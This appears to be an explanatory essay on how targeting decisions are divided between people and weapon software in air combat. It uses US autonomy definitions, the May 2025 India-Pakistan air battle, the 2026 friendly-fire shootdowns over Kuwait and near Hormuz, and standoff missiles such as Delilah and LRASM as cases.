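# Human Control over Missiles and Drones in Air Combat

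## What is decided in an air engagement, and by whom

Air combat includes aircraft fighting other aircraft, aircraft striking targets on the ground or at sea, and crews on the surface firing at targets overhead. Its basic unit is the engagement, the sequence of attacking one target from detection to the weapon's impact. In the early decades, a pilot did nearly all of this by eye, at a range of a few hundred metres. Much of it now happens beyond visual range, where the pilot knows the target only through sensors and data from others, and the weapon steers itself for part of the way. An engagement therefore involves several decisions, and how they are divided between people and software depends on the weapon.

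### One missile, step by step

Suppose a fighter pilot on patrol fires one AIM-120 at one aircraft. The AIM-120, or AMRAAM, is a US radar-guided air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991.

An air engagement starts with a radar echo. The radar may be in the fighter's nose, on the ground, or on an early-warning aircraft far behind, whose crew pass on what they see. Software turns the echoes into a track, the system's record of a moving object, with its position, speed and a label such as friendly or hostile. People decide where the sensors go, but machines have done the detecting for as long as there has been radar.

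Then somebody has to work out what the track is, and many of the worst mistakes begin at this step. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded question to an aircraft. A correct reply marks the aircraft as friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, but it may also be a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code, or a civil aircraft, which carries no military codes. IFF alone can therefore never identify a track as hostile, and the crew needs other evidence, such as where the aircraft came from, how it flies, or what a controller who can see more of the airspace knows. The rules of engagement, a military's standing orders on when its people may fire, set how much evidence is enough. A computer can combine these clues and label the track, but the label alone does not show how good the clues were.

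The pilot now picks a target. If there are a dozen aircraft on the display, the software may rank them and propose the order in which to attack them. Approval to fire is a separate decision. Sometimes the pilot already has that authority, and sometimes a controller or a commander must give it. A commander can also approve firing on anything that meets a certain description in a certain area, before anyone has seen the target.

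Launch takes one press of a button. Before release, the aircraft can pass targeting data to the missile through a physical connector, according to Air Combat Command's *AIM-120 AMRAAM* (2022), a US Air Force fact sheet. The aircraft's fire-control system uses this data to program the missile's autopilot for a "homing basket" near the target, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, an online reference work.

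The missile's flight after launch matters most for the question of control. NAVAIR, the US Navy's command for naval aircraft and their weapons, describes a long-range shot in stages. The missile first heads for the target by inertial guidance, tracking its own motion with onboard instruments. On the way, the launching aircraft sends it new target data by radio, called midcourse updates. Once the target is close enough, the missile switches to its seeker, the sensor in its nose that finds and follows the target. In the AIM-120, the seeker is a small radar with its own transmitter.

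The missile needs updated data during its flight because the target can move a long way before it arrives. If the target is 50 km away at launch, a missile averaging 900 metres a second takes a little under a minute to cover that distance. In that time, a jet flying at 250 metres a second covers about 14 km, and it can change direction.

The pilot selects a track, and the missile receives only a position predicted from that track. When its radar seeker switches on, it searches a volume of space around that position, called the acquisition basket, and may attack whatever is inside. If the intended aircraft is alone there, the missile's target is the one the pilot chose. If a second aircraft has entered the basket, or the track was wrong from the start, the missile may hit something that nobody chose.

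A fuze then detonates the warhead when it senses the target nearby, without anyone's approval. By this point the pilot may be busy with something else. Air Combat Command calls this "launch and leave", and NAVAIR lists as an advantage that the pilot can fire at several targets and then take evasive action while the missiles guide themselves. A pilot who must keep flying towards the enemy to steer a missile is more likely to die. But launching and leaving also means that the person who chose the target may not be watching when the missile's radar comes on. While the aircraft is still sending updates, it has a channel to the missile. Whether a given missile would accept an order to abort over that channel depends on its design, which militaries seldom publish.

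### The weapons

The same steps occur with other weapons, often with hours between them. The ranges below are orders of magnitude from public figures.

| Weapon | What it is | Range | Usual operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-to-air missile | A missile that one aircraft fires at another | About 30–40 km for short-range types, 100 km and more for long-range ones | A fighter pilot |
| Standoff strike missile | A missile for ground or sea targets, launched from outside most of the target's defences | Roughly 200 to 1,000 km | The crew of a fighter or bomber |
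| Loitering munition | An expendable armed drone that waits over an area until a target is found, then dives into it | From about 10 km to about 1,000 km | A soldier or a launch crew on the ground |
| Attack drone | A drone that carries explosives to a target, under a pilot's control or along a programmed route | From a few kilometres for small quadcopters to 2,000 km for the largest one-way types | A pilot with a video link, or a crew that enters the route |
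| Interceptor drone | A small drone built to destroy other drones in flight | Up to a few tens of kilometres | A pilot on the ground |
| Uncrewed fighter | A jet drone that carries air-to-air missiles | Hundreds to thousands of kilometres, plus the reach of its missiles | A supervisor on the ground or in a crewed fighter nearby |
| Surface-to-air missile | A missile that a crew on land or at sea fires at aircraft, missiles or drones | About 5 km from the shoulder, up to about 400 km from the largest launchers | A soldier, a battery crew or a ship's crew |

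Official figures can be coarse. The U.S. Air Force's *AIM-120 AMRAAM* fact sheet gives the missile's range as "20+ miles", while other public estimates run from about 75 km for the earliest versions to 160 km for the latest. Missile categories also overlap. The U.S. Navy notes that crews can launch the AIM-120 from the surface, so it can also serve as a surface-to-air missile.

In a strike on a fixed target, the human choices come in a different order. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, describes a hypothetical Australian Defence Force case in which two F-35A fighters are sent to strike a hardened building with JASSM-ER long-range standoff missiles and lose most of their communications on the way. Planners chose the building before take-off. With little access to headquarters, the pilots weigh fuel, threats and the risk to people near the target, and decide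 to continue by a different approach. After release, the missiles refine their own route and aim-point, and the aircraft leave without further contact. Visser concludes that the machines handle adaptation while people keep "go/no-go authority". That is fair up to the point of release, but the authority ends there, and nobody in the case checks the target again during the missiles' flight. This may not matter much for a building, although the people around it can move, but it matters much more for a ship or an aircraft.

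### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and the loop

The most debated definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". A supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Selecting means identifying a target or group for engagement.

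Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe human control in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop can only watch an attack and stop it, and a person out of the loop can do neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, matches these phrases to the US terms, with "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for full autonomy.

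The primer's categories match the directive's only roughly. The primer contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, whereas the directive counts a weapon with a person on the loop as autonomous. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, points out that US defence policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 definitions don't use it either. US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each attack. Many states would prefer a binding rule of "meaningful human control".

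Neither vocabulary gives a good picture of what happens in the air. The AIM-120, for example, closes on an aircraft with its own radar, perhaps with no link to any person, yet it is semi-autonomous under the US definitions. The Congressional Research Service explains that the categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the weapon's technical sophistication.

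A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous only if its users rely on tactics and procedures that maximise the probability that only the selected targets are in the acquisition basket when the seeker switches on. The label therefore depends partly on how the crew behaves. A pilot who fires at a particular aircraft, on a good track, is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the same pilot fired the same missile into an area to hit any aircraft of a certain model, the label would be hard to defend, because the Department of Defense accepts "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a target group but rules out a general type. Because the definition is based on what the weapon is *intended* to engage, a missile that hits the wrong aircraft is still semi-autonomous. The Department calls this an "unintended engagement".

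Even a particular group of targets becomes hard to define over time. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, gives the example of a brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation. The same problem arises within seconds when a flight of four jets splits up while missiles are on the way.

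The opposite case is a person who authorises a strike on a target that a machine chose. The best-known example comes from Gaza, not air combat, but the same mechanism applies. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli database that combines phone records, social media links and changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranks people as possible targets. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, says that operators often spent about twenty seconds on each name before authorising a strike, with a reported error rate of 10 percent. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so these numbers should be treated with some caution. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike made using a companion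 system for buildings.

The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to find, identify and prioritise possible targets as long as the operator still decides which to select. A weapon that someone fires after looking at a machine's list for twenty seconds would seem to meet this definition. But the person may not have really selected anything, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

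The same hardware can allow different levels of human control, depending on its instructions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with others of its kind. Its US manufacturer, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the person *in* the loop. This is the manufacturer's own account, and a buyer could presumably change the arrangement. A weapon can also change category in flight. Wood and colleagues describe Ukrainian "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the pilot's video link. The pilot is in the loop until the link breaks and out of it afterwards.

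In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) make a different criticism, that the standard definition is too broad to be very useful. Read literally, it covers landmines and decades-old missiles that home in on radars. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry used a much narrower definition, under which an autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". This allowed the ministry to state that it had no such weapons. It has since softened the wording.

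Their remedy is to assess the autonomy of each function separately. They borrow a military breakdown of an engagement into six phases (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and point out that autonomy in one phase is not equivalent to autonomy in another. They worry much less about software that keeps tracking an aircraft a person has already identified than about software that finds the target and hands it to a person to track. This seems right, and it is more useful for judging a particular shootdown than any label for the whole weapon. But their scheme is meant for writing definitions, and it leaves out what the person at the console understood at the time.

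### Four questions for each case

Four questions get closer to what matters in a given engagement:

1. Who selected the target?
2. Who authorised the launch?
3. What did that person know, and how much time was there to check it?
4. Could anyone still stop the weapon afterwards?

For the pilot with the AIM-120, it is fairly clear who decided what. The pilot selected a track, and the pilot or a controller authorised the shot. The decision was based on sensor data and other people's reports, and there was perhaps a minute or two to question them. Any chance to intervene after launch shrank quickly, and there may never have been one.

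Most cases are less clear, because several people and software can all play a part in selecting a target. In another of Visser's scenarios, a surveillance drone reorders its own search, a second aircraft combines the data and tags certain ships, and a mission commander reviews the result and informs headquarters, which may send a strike. The crew that launches the weapon receives a target that software helped to produce and someone else validated.

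Authorisation can come long before the target exists. A crew that switches an air-defence system into an automatic mode has in a sense approved every shot the system then takes, including shots the crew would have refused. The answer to the third question often distinguishes a mistake from a reasonable decision that went wrong. That question is also the hardest to answer from outside, because investigators must reconstruct what was on a screen and how a tired person interpreted it.

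Stopping a weapon requires a cancel button, a working link, a weapon that will accept the order, and someone who notices the error in time. A supervisor of twenty drones, or a pilot who has already turned for home, may have the button and still be unable to stop the weapon.

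## Fighter pilots and air-to-air missiles: the battle of May 2025 and the mistaken shootdowns of 2026

On the night of 7 May 2025, India and Pakistan fought what was probably the largest air battle in decades, almost all of it beyond visual range. Experts estimate that some 110 aircraft took part over about an hour. In the kill that made headlines, it seems that one crew found the target, a pilot elsewhere fired the missile, and a third crew may have guided it. Ten months later, a single pilot apparently shot down three allied jets over Kuwait in daylight, from close enough to see them.

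### India and Pakistan, 7 May 2025

On 22 April 2025, militants killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing the attackers, Pakistan denied it, and early on 7 May India bombed sites in Pakistan that it called terrorist infrastructure. The fullest public account of the battle that followed is Shah and Patel's Reuters report (2025), *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*. They spoke to eight Pakistani and two Indian officials, all anonymous, so the report covers the Pakistani side in far more detail, and much of it is hard to check.

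Air Chief Marshal Zaheer Sidhu, the head of Pakistan's air force, had been sleeping next to the operations room for days when dozens of Indian aircraft appeared on its screen. He sent up Chinese-made J-10C fighters and told his staff to target the Rafales, French-made jets that were India's most prized aircraft and had never been shot down in battle. "He wanted Rafales," said an official who was in the room. After India carried out its strikes, Sidhu ordered his squadrons to switch from defence to attack.

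The two air forces fought at night and at long range, and both largely stayed on their own side of the border. Their pilots fired at aircraft they saw only as tracks on a display. At least one J-10C fired a PL-15, a Chinese missile with its own radar seeker, and the missile hit a Rafale.

The Indian pilots seem to have thought they were out of reach. The Indian officials said their intelligence had estimated the PL-15's range at about 150 km, the figure usually quoted for the export version. Pakistani officials said the shot came from about 200 km, and the Indian officials said it came from even farther away. So the pilots under attack were also making decisions, but with a wrong estimate of the missile's range, and a pilot who believes the missile reaches 150 km has little reason to turn away at 180 km.

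India's government had also restricted what its pilots could attack. The country's defence attaché in Jakarta told a university seminar that India lost aircraft "only because of" a political order not to attack Pakistan's military sites and air defences. That explanation is convenient for an air force that had just lost jets, and it doesn't account for the bad intelligence. But India then changed its tactics and struck air bases and radar sites, which fits the explanation. Both countries also sent drones against each other's air defences before agreeing a ceasefire on 10 May.

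### What is confirmed and what is claimed

The evidence that India lost a Rafale is strong, though India has never acknowledged it. US officials told Reuters within days that India had lost one. France's air chief said in June that he had seen evidence that India lost a Rafale and two other aircraft, one of them a Russian-made Sukhoi. An executive at Dassault, which builds the Rafale, also told French lawmakers that India had lost one.

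Wreckage also points to Indian losses. Writing for the Modern War Institute (2025), a research centre at West Point, Arsalan Bilal cites a *Washington Post* analysis that matched debris to a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, another French-built fighter. One piece, photographed in Indian-controlled territory, had the word "Rafale" on it. The Aviationist (2025), a military aviation site, also reports engine debris and a French air-to-air missile still attached to its pylon. The loss of one Rafale is therefore about as certain as anything from that night, and India probably lost two or three aircraft in all. India's chief of defence staff has admitted to losses without giving a number.

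Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft, but published versions of the claim differ slightly. Bilal lists three Rafales, a MiG-29 and a Su-30, while *The Biggest News from India-Pakistan Air Battle*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists four fighters and a drone. Nobody outside Pakistan has produced evidence for the full count.

The evidence for the 200 km range is weaker than the evidence for the loss itself. The figure comes from unnamed officials, and both sides had a reason to favor a long range, since it advertised Pakistan's new missile and made the Indian pilots' surprise easier to excuse. Bilal wrote in June 2025 that missiles crossed distances of up to 100 miles (160 km). Michael Dahm, a specialist on the Chinese military at the Mitchell Institute, a US air power think tank, thought Pakistan had probably used the export version, which he said had a range of 80 nautical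 miles (about 150 km). The geometry of the shot may explain the different figures, as the flight-time example below suggests.

The two sides also disagree about jamming. Five Pakistani officials said that an electronic attack made the Rafale pilots less aware of what was around them. The Indian officials denied that anyone had blinded the Rafales, but conceded that Pakistan seemed to have disrupted the Sukhois. If the Pakistani account is right, the Indian pilots lacked good information about both the missile's range and the enemy's position.

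### Who decides in a chain of sensors

Dahm described the reported chain of events on a podcast, drawing on *China Space News*, a Chinese defence industry magazine. A ground radar, perhaps part of a surface-to-air missile battery, may have detected the Indian jet first. A J-10C then launched a missile, probably at long range, and an early-warning aircraft sent it midcourse updates by data link. The magazine's shorthand for this was a missile launched by "B" and guided by "C".

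Four Pakistani officials told Reuters that they had linked sensors in the air, on land and in space. Two said that a Pakistani-built system called Data Link 17 connected the Chinese equipment with other hardware, including a Swedish-made surveillance plane. That plane flew well back from the border and sent its radar picture to the J-10Cs. Experts told Reuters that the J-10Cs could then switch off their own radars, which would otherwise have revealed their position.

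A third aircraft may well have guided the PL-15, and militaries have worked towards this for years, but the public evidence for it is thin. Several officials described the sharing of radar data before launch, but none has said on record who updated the missile in flight. Bilal leaves open whether the Swedish-made plane guided it. Dahm's version comes from one trade magazine in China, which sells the missile.

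If the whole chain worked as Dahm described it, it is hard to say who decided to shoot down that particular Rafale. Sidhu set the priority by aircraft type, before anyone had picked out a single jet. A person or software then had to label a track as a Rafale. None of the officials explained how they could tell a Rafale from a Sukhoi at that range, and militaries guard such methods closely. A controller or the pilot matched one J-10C with one track, and the pilot fired. The crew of the early-warning aircraft then had to keep the right track assigned to the missile for about three minutes.

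A US lawyer would probably have no objection to the PL-15 shot. Under the US definitions, a semi-autonomous missile could not have "any Rafale" as its target, but Sidhu gave the order to people, who still had to choose an individual jet. The order did mean that labelling a track as a Rafale largely settled whether to shoot at it.

The J-10C pilot, who would normally get the credit or the blame, may have known the least. With the aircraft's own radar off, the pilot had nothing independent to compare the track with. Pilots in that position can refuse to fire, but they have to base that decision on whether they trust the network. The same is true of a supervisor on the ground overseeing a drone with air-to-air missiles, who is also farther away.

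Whether such a chain is safer or more dangerous than one pilot with one radar depends on whether the people in it have separate information. Comparing two radars that track the same aircraft from different places can reveal errors, and a controller with a wide view may know that a friendly flight is due home on that route. But if five people are all looking at copies of one track, they can all accept the same error, and each may feel more confident because the others agree. Pakistan's network seems to have included several sensors, but it is unknown whether anyone checked one against another that night.

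Aircraft were also easier to identify than usual. The two air forces stayed on opposite sides of a border, so an aircraft's position alone was strong evidence of whose it was. Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, India's deputy army chief, later accused Pakistan of getting "live inputs" from China during the fighting. He offered no evidence, and Pakistan denied it. If he was right, people from a country outside the battle were helping Pakistan find targets.

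### A 200-second flight

How long could anyone have influenced the missile after launch? The PL-15's real flight profile is secret, so the numbers here are round assumptions that make the arithmetic easy:

- The missile flies 200 km from launch to impact, in a straight line.
- It averages 1,000 metres a second.
- The target jet flies at 250 metres a second.
- The missile's seeker switches on when the target is 20 km away.
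- The jet and the missile are flying straight at each other.

The missile's flight takes 200 seconds. In that time the jet travels 250 m/s × 200 s = 50 km, so a missile aimed at the jet's position at launch would miss.

The launching aircraft's computer can allow for this by predicting where the jet will be, but the prediction works only if the jet keeps flying straight, and few pilots in a battle do that for three minutes. When the seeker switches on after 184 seconds, the jet may be anywhere within 46 km of its starting point, a circle of about 6,600 square kilometres. If the acquisition basket is 20 km across (another assumption), it covers about 314 square kilometres, or 5 percent of the circle. The real odds are better than one in twenty, since a jet is likelier to be in some places than others, but they are still too low to plan a long-range shot on.

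If midcourse updates give the missile the jet's new position every ten seconds, however, the jet can move only 2.5 km between updates, so it stays well inside the basket.

After the seeker turns on, the missile and the jet close the last 20 km at 1,000 + 250 = 1,250 metres a second, which takes 16 seconds. If the missile were chasing the jet from behind, it would take about 27 seconds. A real missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, so it would be flying below its average speed by this point and both times would be somewhat longer.

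| Seconds after launch | What happens | Who can still affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot fires at a track | The pilot, and whoever supplied or labelled the track |
| 0 to 184 | The missile flies towards a predicted position, which the updates keep correcting | Whoever sends the updates, who may not be the pilot |
| 184 | The seeker switches on and searches the basket | Perhaps the sender of the updates, if the missile still accepts them |
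| 184 to 200 | The missile homes on what its seeker has found | Probably nobody |

The same arithmetic may explain some of the dispute over range. If a missile flies 200 km while its target flies 50 km, it can reach a jet that was 250 km away at launch and flying towards it, but only 150 km away if the jet was flying directly away. According to The Aviationist, a missile's range depends on altitude, speed, the target's direction and the guidance the missile gets on the way. An air force is therefore wrong to treat 150 km as a fixed limit, even if that figure was once correct for some set of conditions.

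People can influence this missile for up to 184 of its 200 seconds, or 92 percent of the flight. This gives them a lot of control over steering it, but may give them much less over stopping it. If the sender stops sending, an active-radar missile carries on to the last predicted position and switches on its seeker there. To prevent an impact, somebody has to notice the mistake, and the missile has to accept either an abort order or a new position far from any aircraft.

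Older radar-guided missiles give the pilot a cruder but more reliable way to call off a shot. With a semi-active missile, such as the American AIM-7 Sparrow, the launching aircraft has to point its radar at the target until impact, and the missile homes on the reflection. A pilot who has second thoughts can turn the radar away, and the missile loses its target. But the pilot also has to keep flying in the enemy's general direction until the missile hits, which is dangerous. Missiles with active seekers carry their own radar, which removes this danger but also the easy way to call off a shot.

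A pilot can also fire an active-radar missile and turn away at once, with nobody sending it updates. This is safest for the pilot, but it reduces accuracy, as the 5 percent figure shows, and removes any chance to correct an error. During three minutes without updates, an airliner or a friendly jet may fly into the basket. A 200 km shot without updates would therefore be hard to reconcile with the US directive's condition that crews do what they can to keep other aircraft out of the basket.

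One solution is for another aircraft to take over the updates, so that the pilot can leave while the missile still gets fresh data. This extends human influence over the missile, but passes it to someone who did not fire, may not know why the pilot did, and may be handling a dozen other tracks. If that controller sees the track's label change from hostile to friendly at second 150, they have 34 seconds left to understand what has happened and act.

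### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2 March 2026

Unlike the long-range case, the worst friendly-fire loss of the Iran war seems to have involved neither long distance nor networks, so those factors do not seem to explain every mistake.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American bases. Just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. The F-15E is a large two-seat jet that can fight other aircraft and bomb ground targets. All six crew members ejected and survived. The three jets were lost within 15 minutes, according to EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles! Did Kuwait's F/A-18 Shoot Down 3 U.S. F-15s*.

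The same day, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, published *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). CENTCOM attributed the losses to "an apparent friendly fire incident" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and wrote that the jets "were mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses". Kuwait acknowledged this and opened its own investigation, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ruled out enemy fire, as Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* reported.

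"Air defenses" made many people think of a Patriot battery, and early rumours blamed one. Two days later the *Wall Street Journal*, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, wrote that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, a US-made fighter, had fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) summarised the report, which TWZ could not confirm but said fitted the damage. The report is compatible with the phrase "air defenses", since fighters on patrol are part of a country's air defences, but CENTCOM's release names neither the aircraft nor the weapon.

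Officials have not identified the weapon. A video that appeared a few days later seems to show an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E close together in a clear sky. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), by Thomas Newdick, says the footage is probably genuine and the missile was probably an AIM-9 Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking type. One jet spun down with its tail fins gone, yet all six people on the three aircraft survived, which suggests that small warheads exploded behind them. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury* reaches the same view and notes that no official source has confirmed it. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) is more cautious about the video and leaves open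 whether the pilot fired deliberately or after a series of mistakes.

If the missile was a Sidewinder, control was divided very differently than in the PL-15 shot. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that the radar locks on to a nearby aircraft almost immediately, the system points the missile's heat seeker at it, a cue to shoot appears, and the missile launches when the pilot pulls the trigger. The seeker normally locks on to the target before launch, so the missile doesn't have to fly to a distant basket to find it and receives no updates on the way. In round numbers, a missile fired from 3 km behind a jet, averaging 800 metres a second against the jet's 250, would arrive in five to six seconds.

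Five seconds is too short to correct a mistake, so the outcome depended on what the Kuwaiti pilot believed before firing. At that range the pilot could probably see the target, and the former F/A-18 pilot had "genuinely no idea" how anyone could make the mistake. The best suggestion was that a ground controller had given the wrong directions and the pilot had "seen what he wanted to see", though even that seemed barely plausible. An accidental launch might explain the loss of one aircraft, but not three: "Once, yes. Twice, no way. Thrice?" Another fighter pilot suggested that the Kuwaiti might have attacked an ally on purpose. TWZ thought this possible but hard to believe, and nobody has published evidence of a motive.

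Visual identification is less reliable than it sounds, however. In 1994 two US F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over northern Iraq and shot both down, killing 26 people. Newdick wonders whether the Kuwaiti pilot took the F-15Es for Iranian MiG-29s. Both types have two engines and two tail fins, and a pilot expecting a MiG-29 could perhaps mistake an F-15E for one from behind, against a bright sky.

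There was some reason to expect Iranian jets. In the same week, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian Su-24 bombers on their way to attack Al Udeid air base. In June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who claimed to have flown two F-5 fighters against Camp Buehring, a US Army base in Kuwait, on the second day of the war. Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026*, written for the defence publisher Janes, that they took credit for the confusion that led to the shootdowns. The men hid their faces and their story suits Iran, so it proves little on its own. Still, CENTCOM's release mentions attacks by Iranian aircraft.

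Kuwaiti crews were also busy, intercepting 394 attack drones, or more than 65 a day, according to Sandboxx. The war was only in its third day on 2 March, so that total must include later interceptions, but it gives an idea of the pace.

Each missile took seconds to arrive, but the three shootdowns were spread over as much as a quarter of an hour. The only real opportunity to intervene was in that interval, when a Kuwaiti or American controller who realised after the first hit what had happened might have saved the other two aircraft. The F-15E crews may have been unable to help, because a heat-seeking missile gives off no radar signal and they may not have known they were under attack until the warhead exploded. Even a radar warning might not have alarmed them, as TWZ points out, because Kuwaiti F/A-18s were already in the area hunting drones. It is not known whether anyone tried to call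 the pilot off.

Investigators have published very little since. The 5 October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) counts 81 aircraft lost or damaged, including drones. It lists three F-15Es "destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait" and one destroyed over Iran, so friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15Es that the US had lost. The entry cites CENTCOM and does not identify the weapon, shooter or cause. On 24 September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), on the Brazilian aviation site Cavok, noted that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. Kuwait's military said only that it had taken "joint technical measures", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (2026).

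The most useful information missing from the public record is whether the Kuwaiti jet sent an IFF query, whether the American jets answered, and whether the two countries' codes matched that morning. "Technical measures" may mean a fix for a problem of this kind, but it could equally mean a new radio procedure. If the pilot sent a query and got no reply, taking the silence to mean the jets were hostile was an understandable mistake. Firing without sending a query, or despite a reply, would be quite different.

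### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, 4 December 2026

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman and was rescued in good condition with the help of an American drone boat. The US military took two days to explain publicly what had happened, and its explanation changed during that time. That day, an official told the *Washington Post* that the Pentagon was treating the loss as a likely hit by an Iranian surface-to-air missile, according to JNS's *'WSJ': US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz* (2026).

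By Saturday, new evidence had cast doubt on that theory. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* relays a CNN report that US intelligence had seen no flashes on the ground and that intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking each other who had shot the plane down. Iran's armed forces, citing their own air-defence data, said another American F-16 had shot it down, though the semi-official Mehr news agency gave a different account.

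On 6 December, CENTCOM said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". It described the setting as "a highly dynamic operating environment", after several Iranian drone and missile launches against merchant ships and American forces (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A full investigation is under way.

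*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an unnamed US official confirmed to the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the F-16. Officials did not say this on the record. *Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly Fire' After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026), which describes *Newsweek*'s review of the official statements, found that they did not identify the second aircraft's type or the weapon, or explain how the targeting went wrong. The Congressional Research Service's October list does not include the loss, which happened later.

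On the same Sunday, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would stop using the term "friendly fire". Toropin reported that the new term is "Incorrect Targeting". Parnell argued, correctly, that there is nothing friendly about friendly fire. Unlike the old term, which named only the result, the new one sounds like a finding about the cause. But by Parnell's definition it covers every case in which American or allied forces fire on their own side, whatever the cause. CENTCOM's phrase is therefore weaker evidence about the F-16 than it seems.

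The shootdown could have happened in two ways. The crew of the second aircraft may have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian drone or missile and selected it as their target. Or they may have selected and fired at a real drone, and the missile's seeker locked onto the F-16 instead. American fighters in the strait fly close to the drones they are trying to destroy, and a US official told CNN that near misses between American forces were common there and that it is "hard to tell what's what". When a jet and a drone are close together, their tracks can be confused on a screen, and both can also be inside the area where a missile's seeker looks for its target.

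The difference matters for human control. In the first kind of accident, a person chooses the wrong target and the missile hits it. In the second, the person chooses the right target but the missile hits the wrong aircraft, which the Department of Defense elsewhere calls an unintended engagement. The first seems likelier, given the ordinary meaning of "targeting", but the published facts don't settle it. The first calls for better identification, and the second for a remedy such as a minimum distance between friendly aircraft and the target before anyone fires.

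There is much less doubt on this point in the Kuwait shootdowns. One stray missile could plausibly have hit an F-15E, but not three from the same fighter. If the reported account is right, a person selected each jet and pulled the trigger each time. The missiles then worked properly. A heat seeker homes in on hot engines, and an F-15E's engines are as hot as a MiG-29's, so nothing in the missile could catch the pilot's mistake.

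A rule that a person must approve every attack would have changed nothing that morning, because a person approved each one. All three shots would count as semi-autonomous under the US definitions, with a human in the loop, and so would the missile that hit the F-16 if its crew selected a track and fired. An IFF reply, a controller who knew where the American jets were, or a few more seconds to look might have stopped the shots before they were fired. The American inquiry into the F-16 will be worth reading mainly for what it finds about what the second crew had on their displays, whether the F-16 was answering IFF, and who else could see both aircraft at the time.

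## Two standoff strike missiles: Delilah and LRASM

The missiles over Kuwait probably hit within seconds, too quickly for anyone to reconsider. A crew that fires at a truck or a ship from hundreds of kilometres away may wait twenty minutes or more for the impact. This gives people more time to notice a mistake, but the target may also leave, and something else may be there when the weapon arrives.

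Israel's Delilah and the US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) take nearly opposite approaches to human control after launch. Delilah sends video to an operator, who can check the target late in the flight and call off the attack. LRASM carries sensors and software for finding a particular ship, even after the missile has lost all communication.

### The price of distance

Crews who fly close to a target can see what they are attacking, and can guide the weapon themselves or lock it on before launch. Modern air defences often make that too dangerous. *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, a 2005 paper by Britton, Manchanda and Salmond from the British defence company QinetiQ, describes the problem with firing from farther away. During a flight of several minutes, a moving target can travel farther than the missile's seeker can search.

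Delilah's maker states a range of 250 km. At 200 metres a second, the missile takes about 21 minutes to fly that far, during which a truck travelling at 60 km an hour can get 21 km away. As in the PL-15 example, doubling the flight time quadruples the area where the target could be.

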